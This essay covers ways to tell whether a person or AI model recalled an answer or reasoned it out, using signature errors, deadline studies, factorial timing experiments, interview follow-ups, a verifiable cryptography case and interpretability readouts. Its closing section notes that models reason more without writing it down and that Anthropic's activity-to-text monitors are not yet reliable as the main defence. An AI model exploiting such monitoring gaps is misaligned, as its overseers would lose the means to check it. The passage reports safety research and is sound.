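Even a large drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model was relying on memory, because an irrelevant detail can also mislead someone who is reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to graduate economics problems cut models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. The paper treats this as a way to separate recall from reasoning. To tell them apart, it helps to also look at which wrong answers the models give.

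### Errors that only one process would make

*A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* (Low, Butterfill and Michael, 2023) defines a signature limit as a pattern of wrong or poor responses that one process produces and no other process under consideration would produce.

The fly puzzle can be set up to produce such errors. If the cyclists start 60 miles apart and each ride at 10 miles per hour while the fly travels at 30, the correct answer is 90 miles.

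| Wrong answer | Process it points to |
|---|---|
| 15 | Remembering the answer to the classic version |
| 30 | Repeating the fly's speed |
| 45 | Starting the series but stopping after one leg |
| 180 | Taking the shortcut but forgetting that both cyclists move |

With the classic numbers, remembering the answer and repeating the speed would look the same. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong.

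In a typical experiment on how people keep track of each other's beliefs, someone doesn't know that an object has moved, and participants must predict where that person will search for it. Three-year-olds often name the wrong place but look toward the right one. Jason Low and Joseph Watts compared this task with one in which the person was mistaken about an object's identity. Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked correctly in the location task and incorrectly in the identity task, but their spoken answers improved with age in both. Low and colleagues infer that a fast process guides the eyes, that it can't handle mistakes about identity, and that it is at least partly separate from the slower process behind the spoken answers.

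Low and colleagues use signature errors against De Neys, who argues that fast and slow thinking can produce the same responses, since practice can make a slow process fast. They reply that practice shows only that some fast process could reach a given conclusion, not that the particular fast process in question could. Their reply works if the list of candidate processes is complete, but an error stops being a signature once someone thinks of another process that would make it. Low and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts their inference.

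### Deadlines and buttons

A deadline makes almost everybody less accurate, so experimenters test whether a slow person is cautious by comparing their errors with those of others who answer at the same speed. The diffusion model predicts how the three slow thinkers who each averaged 0.80 seconds would perform if the experimenter hurried everyone to an average of 0.50 seconds, and if hurrying only moved their boundaries closer together.

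| Thinker | Unhurried | Correct when hurried to 0.50 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 s, 96% correct | 89% |
| More caution | 0.80 s, 98% correct | 89% |
| Slower uptake | 0.80 s, 87% correct | 75% |
| Longer output delay | 0.80 s, 96% correct | 75% |

Under the deadline, the cautious thinker does exactly as well as the original one. The deadline doesn't distinguish slower uptake from a longer output delay, because someone who needs 0.43 seconds for other things has only 0.07 seconds left to decide. Letting people press a key instead of speaking might distinguish them. If the delay came from finding words, the thinker with the longer delay should again take 0.67 seconds when unhurried and be 89% correct when hurried, while the one with slower uptake should benefit no more than other people.

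The effects of real deadlines are harder to interpret, because hurried people may also guess or take in evidence less well. Researchers can also use a deadline to find out what a person thinks of first, as Bago and De Neys did when they asked for two answers to each problem.

Pointing requires options to point at, and seeing them can supply the answer. A film fan who cannot recall who played the villain may recognise him in a photograph, so she would respond faster even though she had nothing to put into words. An experimenter could instead ask her to press a key as soon as she has the answer, and only then show the photographs, too briefly for her to search them. This would also catch people who press before they have an answer.

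### One step at a time or several at once

The volunteers in Sternberg's memory experiment may have compared the digits one after another or all at once. *Stretching Mental Processes* (Fifić and Little, 2017) explains how to distinguish these possibilities with a factorial experiment, which varies two features in every combination.

A person compares a test item with a list of two items. Neither matches, so the person has to check both. The experimenter makes each comparison either easy or hard. In this invented example, an easy comparison takes 0.2 seconds and a hard one takes 0.3.

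| Comparisons | One after the other | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both hard | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Only the first item hard | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Only the second item hard | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Both easy | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |

The researcher then calculates

contrast = both hard − only first hard − only second hard + both easy

If the person makes the comparisons one after another, the contrast is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0, because each hard item adds its own delay. If the person makes them simultaneously and waits for the slower one, it is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, because a second hard item adds no further delay. If the person could answer as soon as either comparison finished, it would be +0.1. The contrast is also positive if the person pools the evidence from both comparisons, so researchers compare the whole spread of response times to tell these last two cases apart.

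James Townsend and Mario Fifić used this method in 2004 with short nonsense words, making a comparison harder by choosing a listed word that sounded like the test word. In *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology*, Fifić, Van Til and colleagues report that some people searched one item at a time and others searched both at once, a difference that averaging everyone together would have hidden.

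The method requires something like Donders's pure insertion, in that each feature must affect only the comparison it is meant to affect. Fifić and Little say researchers can't establish this beforehand and can only look for signs in the results that it is false. The changes should also not affect accuracy. Response times vary so much that the experimenter needs many answers from each person, so the method can't be used in conversation.

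### Recovering preferences from response times

Gates and colleagues asked people to infer preferences from scripted choices. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) tested such inferences on real choices.

In one experiment, 61 people first chose whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50, or refuse it and get nothing. Someone who minds losing a dollar 1.6 times as much as they enjoy winning one should find the two options equally attractive, since 12/7.5 is 1.6. Forty-four people refused, and the faster refusals tended to come from those who minded losses more. Ranking these 44 people by that one response time gave a correlation of 0.43 with a ranking based on all 30 of their choices.

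Response times can reveal people's preferences even when their choices are hidden. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine Anne and Bob choosing between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. Each takes five seconds, and we don't see what they pick. The later sum then rises to $50. Anne now takes six seconds, so the change has made her decision harder, and she must have been leaning towards the $25. Bob takes four seconds, so his decision has become easier, and he must have been leaning towards waiting.

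With real people, two response times are too noisy for this. Konovalov and Krajbich therefore took the slowest tenth of each person's choices, worked out what preferences would make the options in each equally attractive, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated with estimates from the choices themselves, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.71 across choices about risk, waiting and sharing money. Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same gambles again, the decisions they reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.40 seconds for the ones they repeated.

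This worked because the experimenters set the options, knew how attractive each pair would be to different people, and could compare a person's slow choices with the same person's quick ones. The choices also took only one to three seconds on average. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that on a more complex problem, one researcher might take a long response time as a sign of careful thought and another as a sign of having no evidence either way.

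### A quick answer in an interview

Suppose an interviewer asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The candidate immediately gives the right answer, 23. She may have remembered the number, understood the problem well enough to work it out quickly, or guessed. A lucky guess is unlikely with so many possible numbers, but it would be a serious possibility on a yes-or-no question. The interviewer can ask more questions to find out which explanation is right.

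| Follow-up question | Remembers only the number | Understands the problem | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you met this question before? | Yes, if she is honest | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Why so few? | Can't say, or recites an explanation | 23 people make 253 pairs, and any pair could match | Has no reason |
| What if a year had four times as many days? | 23 again, or 92 | About 46 | Another guess |
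| How many people before one probably shares your birthday? | 23 again | About 250 | Another guess |
| If files get random labels from a million, how many before two probably match? | Doesn't see the connection | About 1,200 | Another guess |

The question about the longer year is especially useful because a wrong answer can reveal the mistake behind it. Someone who says 92 has assumed that four times as many days require four times as many people. Doubling the number of people is enough, because it roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

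Suppose the interviewer thought after the first answer that there was an 80% chance the candidate had only remembered the number and a 20% chance she understood the problem. If 5% of people who only remember the number would say "about 46", and 60% of those who understand the problem would, this reply raises the probability that she understands it to 75%. A pause before the reply should not count against her, since the question is meant to make her think.

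She could also have learned the general rule that the number of people needed grows with the square root of the number of days. That rule is useful, but applying it would still be using a remembered method. To see how she reasons without it, the interviewer could ask how she would approach the problem of three people sharing a birthday. The answer, 88, is too hard to work out on the spot, but she could sensibly start by counting groups of three.

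Asking candidates how they approached a problem also helps, though less. In *Using metacognitive prompts to explore student reasoning trajectories*, Sowles, Rosen and Stetzer (2022) gave 202 students a physics problem with a tempting wrong answer, then asked about their first idea and their approach. Students who had changed their minds took 105.7 seconds on average, compared with 64.2 for those who had not. Only a third of the students who kept their first idea were right. About half of those who said they had started from physics concepts were right, compared with a fifth of those who said they had started from a gut feeling.

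### When the process does not matter

An observer can skip these tests if the answer is easy to check, as in a recent case from cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to verify digital signatures. Each curve came from a number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation was that an NSA employee had made them by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

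In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from, without mentioning this story. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock.

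The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own program to check it. He explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that the generator produces a string of bytes, and each run of 20 is a candidate seed. If the clock reads 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the curve called P-256. The match can't be a coincidence, because there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. Even someone who tried 10,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 would have about one chance in 10³⁶ of hitting a particular one.

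The result would be just as well established if Claude had taken a year, remembered an obscure document or made a lucky guess. How Claude found it matters only to someone who wants to know how capable Claude is. The check does not explain why the NSA published only about half of the acceptable seeds that the generator gives, and Valsorda could not find out. He calculates that even if the NSA could freely choose the clock time and candidate, it would have had only about a billion options, too few to find a curve with the kind of rare weakness that critics had proposed.

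Nobody can check a forecast in this way when it is made, and a single outcome is little evidence of the forecaster's skill. If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, it would typically take about 140 forecasts before the better one's record was 20 times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 60%. Advice is even harder to judge, because someone who accepts a job on a friend's recommendation never finds out how the other job would have gone. Without a long record on similar questions, an observer has more reason to ask how the adviser reached the conclusion.

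### Looking inside a model

With an AI model, researchers can also examine the computation itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words, based on how small changes in that activity affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. An earlier version gave every position in a text equal weight, including some that added mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activity and largely discards the groups that translate badly. It more reliably identifies the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

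Such a tool could help separate recall from reasoning. Suppose a model is asked when the director of *Jaws* was born and answers in one word. A readout of "Spielberg" from its middle layers would suggest that it identified the director first. Without that readout, the model might have stored the year with the film, or the tool might have missed the step. Even a clear readout doesn't prove that the model used the name. To test that, researchers would have to replace the activity representing Spielberg with activity for another director and see whether the year changed.

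This kind of evidence is becoming more important because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But a full account of how a model works has proved difficult to get. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that goal towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
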